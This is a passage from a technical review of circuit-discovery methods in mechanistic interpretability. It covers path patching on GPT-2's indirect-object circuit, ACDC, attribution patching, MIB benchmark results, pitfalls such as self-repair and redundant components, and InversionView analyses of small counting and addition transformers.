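| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | queries of the name movers | attend to the second "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0; also 0.10 | values of the S-inhibition heads; keys for 0.10 | attend to the first "John"; 0.1 and 3.0 find repeats in random text |
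| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; also 5.8, 5.9 | values of the S-inhibition heads; keys for 5.8 and 5.9 | attend to "went"; 5.5 and 6.9 continue repeated random text |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | keys of 5.5 and 6.9 | attend one position back in random text |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the logits, after knocking out the name movers | four resemble name movers; the rest vary |

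The table lists 26 heads. The third column comes from path patching, and the names of the groups are based mainly on the evidence in the fourth column, which is uneven. For instance, Wang and colleagues say they had no time to check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy positions.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit covers

With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the logit difference differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues put the circuit's faithfulness at 87 percent. Removing groups of heads from the circuit gives a rough idea of how much each group matters. The logit difference was 0.24 without the four S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads, and 1.31 without the previous-token heads. Without the negative name movers it was 4.07, higher than the full model's.

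A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still lack heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues tried a reduced circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, closer than the full circuit's. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, reasoning that a complete circuit should lose as much as the model does. The full circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a greedy search, which added heads to the set one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets for which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

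The circuit did predict a way to mislead the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about the gift, and the model then preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When they added a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so an extra sentence alone does not explain the increase. They concede that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

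### Automating the search

At each step of the trace, a person had to look at a chart of effects, decide which heads counted, and choose the next receivers. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, handed this part of the work to an algorithm, ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and goes through it from the output to the input. At every component it takes the incoming edges one by one, gives each its counterfactual value, and checks whether the model's predictions move much further from the original ones. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph that remains so far and $e$ the edge under test, ACDC removes $e$ for good when

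$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the researcher sets the threshold $\tau$. Because every removed edge stays patched during later tests, ACDC partly accounts for how edges combine. This also means the result can depend on the order of the tests, which Conmy and colleagues observed in one of their experiments.

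"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on circuits that people had already traced by hand. GPT-2 small uses one of them to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had also found all 68, and these edges covered all five types of component in the circuit.

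On the indirect-object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when the measure was the logit difference, because removing them improves the score. With the divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Its performance also varied greatly with the choice of counterfactual inputs. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with counterfactual activations but recovered the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-traced circuits are an uncertain standard, because the people who traced them probably included some edges that do nothing and missed others that matter.

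Testing edges individually takes a number of model runs that grows with the number of edges, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for models with millions of edges. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects together. It treats the measure $M$ as a straight line around the reference run, so that replacing an activation $a$ with $a'$ changes it by about

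$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

One forward pass on each input gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. For an edge, the activation difference comes from the sender's output and the gradient comes from the receiver's input.

The approximation fails where the function's slope changes. In the earlier example, $f_1(a) = \max(0, a - 4)$ has an input of 3 on the counterfactual run. The slope there is zero, so the estimated effect of any change to that input through $f_1$ is zero. But restoring $f_0$'s output to $f_1$ raises the input to 5 and the output from 0 to 1. Averaging the slope over many points between 3 and 5 gives one half, and multiplying that by the input change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

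Attribution patching with integrated gradients does this kind of averaging. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used five steps. One variant takes the steps between the two inputs' embeddings and needs about five times as much compute as plain attribution patching. The other takes them between the inputs' activations in each layer, which multiplies the compute again by the number of layers.

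*APP*, short for accelerated path patching, measures effects exactly but on fewer heads. It first prunes the model by scoring each head from its weights and activations, which takes only a few runs. A second version of the score uses the difference between a head's activations on the reference and counterfactual inputs, $|W| \cdot \lVert X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}} \rVert_2$, so that heads specific to the task rank higher. APP keeps the heads that survive either pruning, which removes 56 percent of all heads on average, and runs ordinary path patching on those that remain. It then adds a head to the circuit if the head's effect is enough standard deviations above the average, which avoids selecting heads by inspecting charts.

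Across five tasks and four models, this cut the computation by 60 to 93 percent. The resulting circuits recovered 70 percent of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76 percent for path patching without pruning. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 18 of the 19 heads it found were among the 21 from the full search, but recovery was 82 percent, compared with 97 percent for the full search. In GPT-2 large, it found only 92 of the full search's 193 heads, and recovery was 68 percent instead of 93. Both searches covered only attention heads, not MLPs. In one task, pruning alone gave a somewhat larger circuit that performed better than the path-patching circuit, even though it lacked over a quarter of that circuit's heads. The path-patching circuit may therefore be only one of several that can perform the task.

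### Where the benchmarks stand

Until 2025 most new search methods came with their own tests. Mueller and colleagues set up a shared benchmark, MIB, with fixed counterfactual inputs for four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models run from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Brunello and colleagues tested their path scores on this benchmark. For a measure $m$ such as the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

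$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component patched. MIB computes this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards circuits that perform well and can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components like the negative name movers. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the model and is best at zero.

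Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so that they could check a method's edges against the true ones. They score each method by the chance that it ranks a true edge above a false one, and guessing should give about 0.5. The table shows this edge score, along with the second kind of area for two models, all on the indirect-object task.

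| Method | GPT-2 small (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Path scores of Brunello and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

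Oddly, exact patching did worse than its approximations, and on the known circuit it did worse than random edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They add that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges. This second point is sound, but it cannot explain the gap by itself, because attribution patching also scores edges one at a time. Exact patching was too slow to run on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B. Integrated gradients between inputs was the best method on average.

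A competition on the benchmark followed later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several gradient methods and a learned edge filter. For GPT-2 small on indirect objects, this raised the area under the curve to 2.43, from 1.85 for integrated gradients between inputs. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and its circuits stayed closest to the model's behaviour on several tasks. On indirect objects, the distance from the model's behaviour is now so close to zero that little improvement is possible. None of the new methods had a score for the harder science questions, on which the best distance was still 0.18, from plain attribution patching.

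Work in 2026 has examined problems that these scores do not measure. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding circuits in models with billions of parameters, and identifies constructing good prompt pairs as the main practical obstacle to studying new tasks. Researchers now also use language models as assistants in this work, and an assistant that can recall a familiar circuit from its training data may do well on a test without analysing anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and cites published work on it, wrongly crediting Anthropic. GPT-5 gets the main groups of heads right, but says that the S-inhibition heads suppress the logit of "John" directly, whereas path patching traced their effect through the name movers' queries.

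*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that existing circuit benchmarks, including MIB, score only whether a method finds the right components and edges. People still do most of the work of explaining what those components do, and the paper proposes what it describes as the first benchmark for language-model agents on this task.

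## What a measured connection, or a missing one, establishes

Suppose a researcher patches the path from head 7.9 to the query of head 9.9 and the logit difference falls, averaged over many pairs of sentences. This shows only that changing what travels along the path changes the output on this distribution of inputs, with this counterfactual and this metric. The researcher cannot tell from this result whether the path carries a name, a position or something else that differs between the sentences in each pair.

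The result can depend on which inputs and which metric the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names in their sentences, so a path that matters only for longer names would have no effect in their tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make no claims about inputs outside the distribution they tested.

If the metric is probability, the same change in a logit can look small or large. Adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.7 percent or from 30 to 76 percent, depending on where it started. The logit difference avoids this problem but can make a damaging patch appear to help. When a researcher restores activations in a counterfactual run, the model usually starts with a much higher logit for the wrong name, and a patch that merely damages the model will lower that logit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately and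 computing several metrics, since each takes little computation once the model has run.

### When the counterfactual shares the feature

A path shows no effect if the reference and counterfactual inputs agree on the feature it carries, even if the model uses that feature. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues probably encountered this with their "The organization estimates that N-" prompts, which GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1 percent of the time. They changed the input along all paths through one head, either by adding random noise to the embedding of N or by replacing N with another number. They also made each change for all heads together.

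| Heads changed | Chance of a number, after noise | Chance of a number, after another N | Shift among numbers, after noise | Shift among numbers, after another N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| all | 26.9% | 88.1% | 0.883 | 3.393 |

The last two columns give the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions over completions that are numbers, which measures how much the model's predictions for the next number change.

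Heads 5.6 and 6.1 seem to matter when the number is corrupted with noise, but not when it is replaced with another number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that the two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. If so, both results are right. Replacing 47 with 83 leaves a number in place, so the heads pass on the same thing as before. Noise can stop the embedding from representing a number, and the model then becomes less likely to write one next. The two heads would therefore belong in an explanation of why the model writes a number, but not in a list of the heads that transmit the size of N.

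Noise, like zeroing, can produce activations that did not occur in training. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which method represents the true mechanism more accurately without knowing that mechanism.

The standard reply is to use several counterfactuals. Heimersheim and Nanda advise small changes when searching for components, to narrow down what each one tracks, and wide variation when confirming a circuit. In their example, swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a sentence about who leads which country reveals components that distinguish the two people but misses any that register only that the answer is a country. A third sentence could reveal those. For the number prompts, replacing N with an ordinary word would test the speculation about heads 5.6 and 6.1 without noise. Using several counterfactuals still tests only the features that somebody has thought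 to vary, so a null result does not rule out the others.

### Effects that cancel, and effects too small to keep

If patching a path raises the logit difference by 2 on half the sentences and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average effect is zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend averaging a quantity that is never negative, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and patched outputs. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the divergence also responds to changes in the output unrelated to the behaviour under study.

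Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel. If a model has to name the bigger of two animals, some components will favour whichever animal's name is more common in text. When researchers add the same prompts with "smaller" in place of "bigger", these effects cancel in the average loss, leaving the effects of the components that deal with size.

Averaging can also hide a component that works on only a few inputs. A head that changes the logit difference by 3 for only one name in a hundred has an average effect of 0.03. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, observed a few components in the indirect-object task that responded only to a particular name. Looking at the effects prompt by prompt solves this problem, but using a non-negative metric does not.

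The effects of two routes from the same component can also cancel on a single input. Activation patching then shows no effect under any metric, while path patching can still measure each route. Kramár and colleagues found near-cancellations in Pythia-12B, an open language model, where two neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. Attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation, had missed both neurons, because a small error in estimating either of two large opposing effects can exceed their sum. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

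Thresholds cause a different kind of omission. ACDC discards an edge if removing it increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$. These increases add up over the search, so the final divergence is only guaranteed to be below $\tau$ times the number of discarded edges. For the roughly 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small and a threshold of 0.001, this bound is about 32, which is far too large to be useful. A thousand edges could each have an effect just under the threshold and together account for much of the behaviour.

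Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues guard against this by patching all the discarded paths at once, which measures their joint effect. Kramár and colleagues offer a partial check for methods that rank components by estimated effect. They patch random subsets of the components that the ranking left out and derive a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them. The bound applies to individual components, so many small ones could still matter together. Any upper limit on the information that reaches a receiver is also too low if it leaves out edges that the search missed.

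### Redundant components

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a majority vote to show that a hypothesis can score perfectly and still be incomplete. In their example, five identical components all vote for "Mary" on the reference sentence and for "John" on the counterfactual, and the output follows the majority. Patching any one component leaves four votes for "Mary" and the output unchanged, so each component looks unimportant. A hypothesis that lists only three of the five scores 100 percent, because giving the other two the counterfactual input still leaves a majority for "Mary". All ten possible lists of three score the same, though each omits two components that vote.

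The proportion explained measures whether the listed components are sufficient to produce the behaviour, and these three are. A complete account would list all five. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect something similar in real networks when several correlated heuristics feed a function that saturates, because a subset with most of the weight can then determine the output almost by itself. A search like ACDC, which keeps discarded edges patched, would discard two of the five components and stop, and the order of the tests would determine which two.

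Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, patching one of them in the reference run has no effect, but restoring one in the counterfactual run brings the answer back. This fails with five voters, because restoring one gives only one vote for "Mary" against four for "John". The completeness test of Wang and colleagues, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, does better. Removing two of the three listed voters from both leaves the full model with three votes for "Mary" and the circuit with one. But the researcher has to find a set of heads whose removal reveals such a difference, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

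### Later components that compensate

Each of the five voters behaves the same way whatever happens to the others. But in language models, later components change their output when an earlier one is disabled, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

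For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the replacement also disrupts later layers that use the output. In one example from McGrath and colleagues, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than before. Some MLP blocks that normally push the top answer down also did so less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain the ability to compensate.

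Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output removes this contribution, but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, including Pythia-1B, which they tested on a million tokens. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution so that the model did better without the head.

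Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from layer normalisation, which researchers usually treat as fixed. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer with nothing but the normalisation after it, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

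where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after. If the correct token's logit is 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the head contributed 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 percent change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

Path patching is partly protected from self-repair. When Wang and colleagues measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they hold the other heads fixed, so no backup head can respond, although MLP blocks and the normalisation still can. A patch to the query of a layer 9 head is less protected, because all later components run normally and may compensate for the change.

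Heimersheim and Nanda add that compensation is typically incomplete. They cite about 70 percent from McGrath and colleagues, which leaves enough of an important component's effect to notice. This is reassuring for averages over many prompts, but it does not justify multiplying a measured effect by a constant to correct for compensation. Rushing and Nanda found heads with substantial direct effects that had no clear relation to the change in the logit when the heads were removed.

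### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Many researchers find a component by patching and then ablate it, for instance by setting its output to zero, to confirm that it matters. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves for an idealised model that the two operations need not agree. In this model each component $i$ adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input. The sign of a linear function of the stream decides between two outcomes, and $\beta_i$ is the effect on that function of one unit of component $i$. For a source input $A$ and a receiving input $B$, the two operations change the value on $B$ by

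$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

Patching measures how much the component's contribution differs between the inputs, while ablation measures how much it contributes on one of them. Neither quantity bounds the other. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on $B$ and 1 on $A$, so that the totals are −1 and 2. Patching either component from $A$ into $B$ raises the total to 0.5 and flips the decision, but deleting either one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. A component that contributes −3 on both inputs has no effect when patched, but deleting it can reverse the decision. The number prompts fit this second pattern if heads 5.6 and 6.1 respond to the presence of a number, although noise is not the same as deletion.

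Khemais uses simple algebra to show that patching a component can have a large effect, and ablating it a small one, even when later components repair nothing. This pattern alone therefore does not justify the common inference that later components repaired the damage. Khemais's result does not account for the Hydra effect, because McGrath and colleagues replaced outputs with values from other prompts and saw later layers change their contributions.

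Khemais also trained small transformers to look up a value by its key, with a marker indicating whether the prompt contained the key itself or a substitute. In one of them, patching a single MLP block moved the output a median of 1.043 times as far as replacing the whole input would have, and flipped the answer in 85 percent of cases. With the weights feeding that block ablated, the model still answered 57 percent of the prompts in the affected format correctly. The theorem assumes that changing one component doesn't change what the others contribute. In tests on 39 combinations of ablated components, the idealised model's predictions tended to get worse as the interaction between components grew.

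### Whether a circuit belongs to one task

A component can also pass both kinds of test for a reason that has little to do with the task. Li and Subramani examined this by comparing circuits across their six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the components and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

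They measured consistency as the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. They repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components. They computed the scores with either attribution patching with integrated gradients or relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a backward signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

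| Unit and scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The same heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks removing them does more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, which makes them necessary by the usual standard. But removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neurons are fairly specific to a task but rarely the same from one prompt to the next. The circuits also depend on the scoring method. Component circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared on average 23 percent of their combined members, while those that integrated gradients found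 for different tasks shared 56 percent.

Li and Subramani did not use path patching, so their results do not rule out that two tasks use the same components but connect them differently. Deleting a whole MLP block removes everything it contributes, including what all six tasks need, so some of the overlap comes from the test itself. But they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with average activations instead of zeros.

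In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. Earlier researchers, including Merullo and colleagues in their work on GPT-2 Medium, had taken shared components as a sign that a model uses the same algorithm for two tasks. Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and school science questions, so some shared components may be necessary for almost any task. They also allow that these components may perform general operations that many tasks reuse, such as retrieving an item from the prompt.

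## What is kept and what is dropped in models that count and add

In a model that counts letters, a head might pass on the letters themselves, their positions or only their number, and path patching does not show which. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) studied this question in two small transformers, one that counts letters and one that adds three-digit numbers. In both tasks we know what information a correct solution has to keep and what it can drop.

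Every activation sorts the model's possible inputs into groups, where two inputs belong to the same group if they produce the same activation. A later component that receives only this activation must give the same output for every input in a group. A component abstracts when it also gives the same output for inputs from different groups.

A model might be given the strings "aab|a", "aba|a", "bba|b" and "abb|a" and have to count how often the letter after the bar occurs before it. The full text distinguishes all four strings. An activation that encodes the letter and its count puts the first two in one group, because they differ only in order. An activation that encodes only the count adds "bba|b" to that group and leaves "abb|a" on its own.

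Patching cannot easily distinguish a head that passes on both the letter and the count from one that passes on only the count. If the rest of the model ignores the letter, replacing either head's output on "aab|a" with its output on "bba|b" leaves the answer at 2. To see the difference, one has to look at the activation itself.

### Finding the inputs that an activation treats alike

In a real network, two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same vector, so Huang and colleagues group inputs whose activations are close. For an input of interest with activation $z$, they define the preimage within a tolerance $\epsilon$ as

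$$B_{\epsilon}(z) = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of valid inputs, $f(x)$ is the activation that the model computes on $x$, and $D$ is a distance. For the two small models the distance is $\lVert f(x) - z \rVert / \lVert z \rVert$ and the tolerance is 0.1. An input is therefore inside if its activation differs from $z$ by a vector at most a tenth as long as $z$.

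The activation encodes a property if all the inputs in the set share it and inputs without it fall outside the set. If a property varies freely among the inputs in the set, the activation has dropped it.

The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so Huang and colleagues usually sample from the preimage instead of listing it.

1. They run the original model on many inputs and store its activations. A second network, the decoder, learns to write out the input when given one of these activations and a label for where in the model it came from. For each small model, the decoder trained on 100 million examples.
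2. They give the decoder the activation of interest and let it write many inputs. Because it learned to recover the exact input, they add noise to the activation or make the sampling more random to get a wider variety.
3. They run every proposed input through the original model, measure the distance, and sort the proposals into those inside the tolerance and those outside.
4. A person compares the two sets and looks for what the inputs inside have in common.

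Because of the third step, a bad proposal does little harm. Missing part of the preimage is more serious, because it makes the activation look more informative than it is. For example, if the decoder proposed only strings with "g" after the bar, the activation would seem to encode that letter even if any letter gave nearly the same vector.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder misses inputs within the tolerance in the addition task, which has only 810,000 possible inputs. For eight activations, they computed every input's distance from the activation and the probability that the decoder would write that input. No input within the tolerance had an unusually low probability. In other cases, they wrote counterexamples by hand, and these always fell outside the tolerance. The full check covers only those eight activations, all from one small model, and is impossible for ordinary text.

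They look at every input within the tolerance because the closest few can mislead. When they computed the activation at the plus sign for all inputs, no two were more than 0.0184 apart, so a tolerance of 0.1 includes every input. Replacing this activation with its average changed the model's predictions by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of less than one millionth. Yet for one sum that begins "982+", the eight closest samples at the plus sign all began with 98, which alone would suggest that the activation encodes the first two digits.

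### Counting: the letter goes and the number stays

The counting model has two layers with one head each, and its residual stream has 64 dimensions. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should continue with 8. Each string mixes three letters, each occurring one to nine times. Huang and colleagues generated 1.56 million strings, trained the model on three quarters of them, and measured 99.53 percent accuracy on the rest.

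At the letter after the bar, the first head attends to earlier occurrences of the same letter. Huang and colleagues examined the stream at this position for a string in which "g" occurs three times. Before the first MLP block, all the samples within the tolerance had "g" after the bar, but "g" did not always occur three times, and two strings with four were closer than one with three. After the MLP block, only strings with three were within the tolerance. For another string, with seven "a"s, samples with eight were about 0.065 away before the MLP block and at least 0.158 away after it. The MLP block makes an imprecise count more precise by moving the activations for different counts further apart.

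The second head acts at the colon, where it attends almost entirely to the letter after the bar. Its output for the string with three "g"s is close to its output for strings with three "c"s or three "m"s. The activation this head reads distinguishes those strings, so this is an abstraction in the sense defined above. Dropping the letter suits the task because the answer depends only on the count. Some information about the letter remains, since for a string with five "m"s, a much smaller tolerance admitted only strings whose counted letter was "m" or "t".

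To confirm the route, Huang and colleagues used activation patching with strings that differ in one letter before the bar, which changes the count. Three head outputs could carry the count: the first head's output at the counted letter, its output at the colon, and the second head's output at the colon. They replaced these one after another and credited each with the further change in the logit difference between the two counts.

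| Order of replacement | First head at the letter | Second head at the colon |
|---|---|---|
| From the lower layer up | the whole effect | almost none |
| From the upper layer down | none | the whole effect |

Whichever head is considered first accounts for everything, and the other adds almost nothing. This is expected if the later head gets the count only from the earlier one, and the earlier head affects the answer only through the later one.

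These swaps confirm the path the count takes, but they do not test whether the second head drops the letter after the bar, because they leave that letter unchanged. The evidence that the head drops it comes from the distances.

The swaps also leave the length of the string unchanged. When Huang and colleagues took replacement activations from random strings with a different count, other parts of the model contributed too. Longer strings tend to contain more of each letter, and the model uses position embeddings as a rough guide to the count. The first head's output at the colon adds approximate information about the length and about which letters occur. At the bar, the first head sometimes roughly counts one particular letter, such as "x", and the model uses that count at the colon if that is the letter to be counted. Accordingly, the samples for the second head's output matched the original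 string in count and roughly in length.

Huang and colleagues point out that path patching would be awkward to apply to this model because the letters to be counted are at different positions in every string. If each component is a single node for all positions, the circuit links the embeddings, heads and MLP blocks but does not show how they count. If each position has its own node, every string has a different circuit, and researchers still have to work out what the circuits have in common.

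### Adding: which digits survive, and how exactly

The addition model has two layers with four heads each and a 32-dimensional stream. It reads sums of three-digit numbers, such as "362+405=", one character at a time and writes the answer the same way. On the quarter of the sums held out from training, it got 98.01 percent of the answers completely right.

The first digit of a three-digit answer depends on the two hundreds digits and on whether the tens digits produce a carry. The model gathers this information at the equals sign. In the first layer, heads 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 each encode one or both hundreds digits, and together they always encode both. Head 0.3 encodes the tens digits. In one example these were 1 and 6, and the samples inside the tolerance had the same or nearby digits. After the stream combines the outputs of all four heads, it still has the exact hundreds digits, but it mainly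 retains only whether the tens digits produce a carry. The second layer mostly passes on what the first supplies.

These activations also drop information about which number a digit came from. Swapping the hundreds digits of the two numbers hardly changes the activations, just as it does not change the sum.

A head can pass on information about a digit that it does not attend to. In one example, head 0.3 attended almost entirely to an 8 in the tens place of the second number, yet in all the samples inside the tolerance, the first number's tens digit was at least 4. Huang and colleagues tried sums with a smaller digit there and found that their activations were far from the original. The head would have attended differently if that digit were smaller, so its attention to the 8 limits what the digit can be. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that this head passes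 on nothing about the first number.

A head usually keeps information about the two individual digits, even though only their sum matters for addition. In one example, the activation encodes the digits 2 and 5 separately, and the activations for other pairs that add up to 7 are far from it. Huang and colleagues found activations that encode the sum alone only when the tens digits add up to 9. Then 7 and 2, 6 and 3, 8 and 1, and 5 and 4 all give nearly the same vector. They also found intermediate cases, such as an activation for which the hundreds digits could be either 2 and 8 or 3 and 7.

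When the tens digits add up to 9, the ones digits can affect the hundreds. For instance, 362 + 437 is 799, but 362 + 439 is 801, because the carry from the ones produces another carry from the tens. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model groups these inputs because they need special treatment. But they found no path that reliably brings the carry from the ones place to the equals sign, although some heads in the second layer occasionally have vague information about that carry.

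The model's mistakes fit this finding, because the tens digits add up to 9 in every one of them. The model gets 80.06 percent of these sums right in testing, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the vague information helps. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of tens digits add up to 9, so these sums make up a tenth of the data. A 20 percent error rate on them gives 2 percent overall, which matches the model's total error rate. To predict which sums go wrong, Huang and colleagues needed to know which digits each connection carries, as well as which heads are connected.

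They tested the routes by patching again. When they changed the hundreds digits, heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1 mattered for the first digit of the answer, while 0.3 and 1.2 did not. When they changed the tens digits, 0.3 did matter. They also patched for the later digits of the answer, where the model has to handle both three-digit and four-digit answers. The smallest possible sum is 200, so an answer that starts with 1 must have four digits. For the third digit of the answer, the first layer works the same way in both cases, but the second layer fetches the tens digits if the answer has four digits and the ones digits if it has three. Across all these experiments, no head output left out of their account had more than 5.92 percent of the total effect.

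### The same method on GPT-2

Huang and colleagues then applied the method to the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They trained a decoder on sentences like the one about Mary and John and measured the distance between activations as one minus their cosine similarity. For name mover 9.9, all the samples inside the tolerance had the same recipient as the original sentence. For S-inhibition head 7.3, the names varied, but the giver always came first in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues had needed a series of specially designed counterfactual sentences to separate names from positions in these heads.

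The samples agree with the roles that Wang and colleagues inferred for 23 of the 26 heads, all but 0.1, 0.10 and 5.9. Wang and colleagues supposed that 0.1 and 0.10, two of the duplicate-token heads, copy the position at which the repeated name first appeared. The samples indicate that these heads copy the name itself. Path patching shows that both heads affect the S-inhibition heads, which is consistent with either reading.

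For head 5.9, the samples had almost nothing in common, although Wang and colleagues had measured a notable effect of this head on the output. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may signal that the sentence contains two names and that one is repeated. The decoder trained only on sentences with this pattern, and a preimage only shows distinctions among the inputs in $\mathcal{X}$, so the method cannot reveal such a signal.

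In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, one grouping leads to an error. Huang and colleagues examined 25 heads on prompts about facts, and the samples for one head were all related to Canada. They included York University, which is in Toronto, and "U of York", but not "University of York", which is in England. The model's twelve most likely next tokens included "Toronto" and "Canada" after "U of York is located in", and "England" and "Yorkshire" after "University of York is located in".

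The method was also harder to apply to this larger model. The decoder had to be a 24-layer language model instead of a two-layer one, and only 36.0 percent of its proposals fell within the tolerance of 0.1, compared with 88.6 percent for addition. It often generated too few close inputs to compare, so Huang and colleagues raised the tolerance to 0.25. They note that a shortage of samples can mean either that few inputs are close or that the decoder fails to find them.

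### What the tolerance decides

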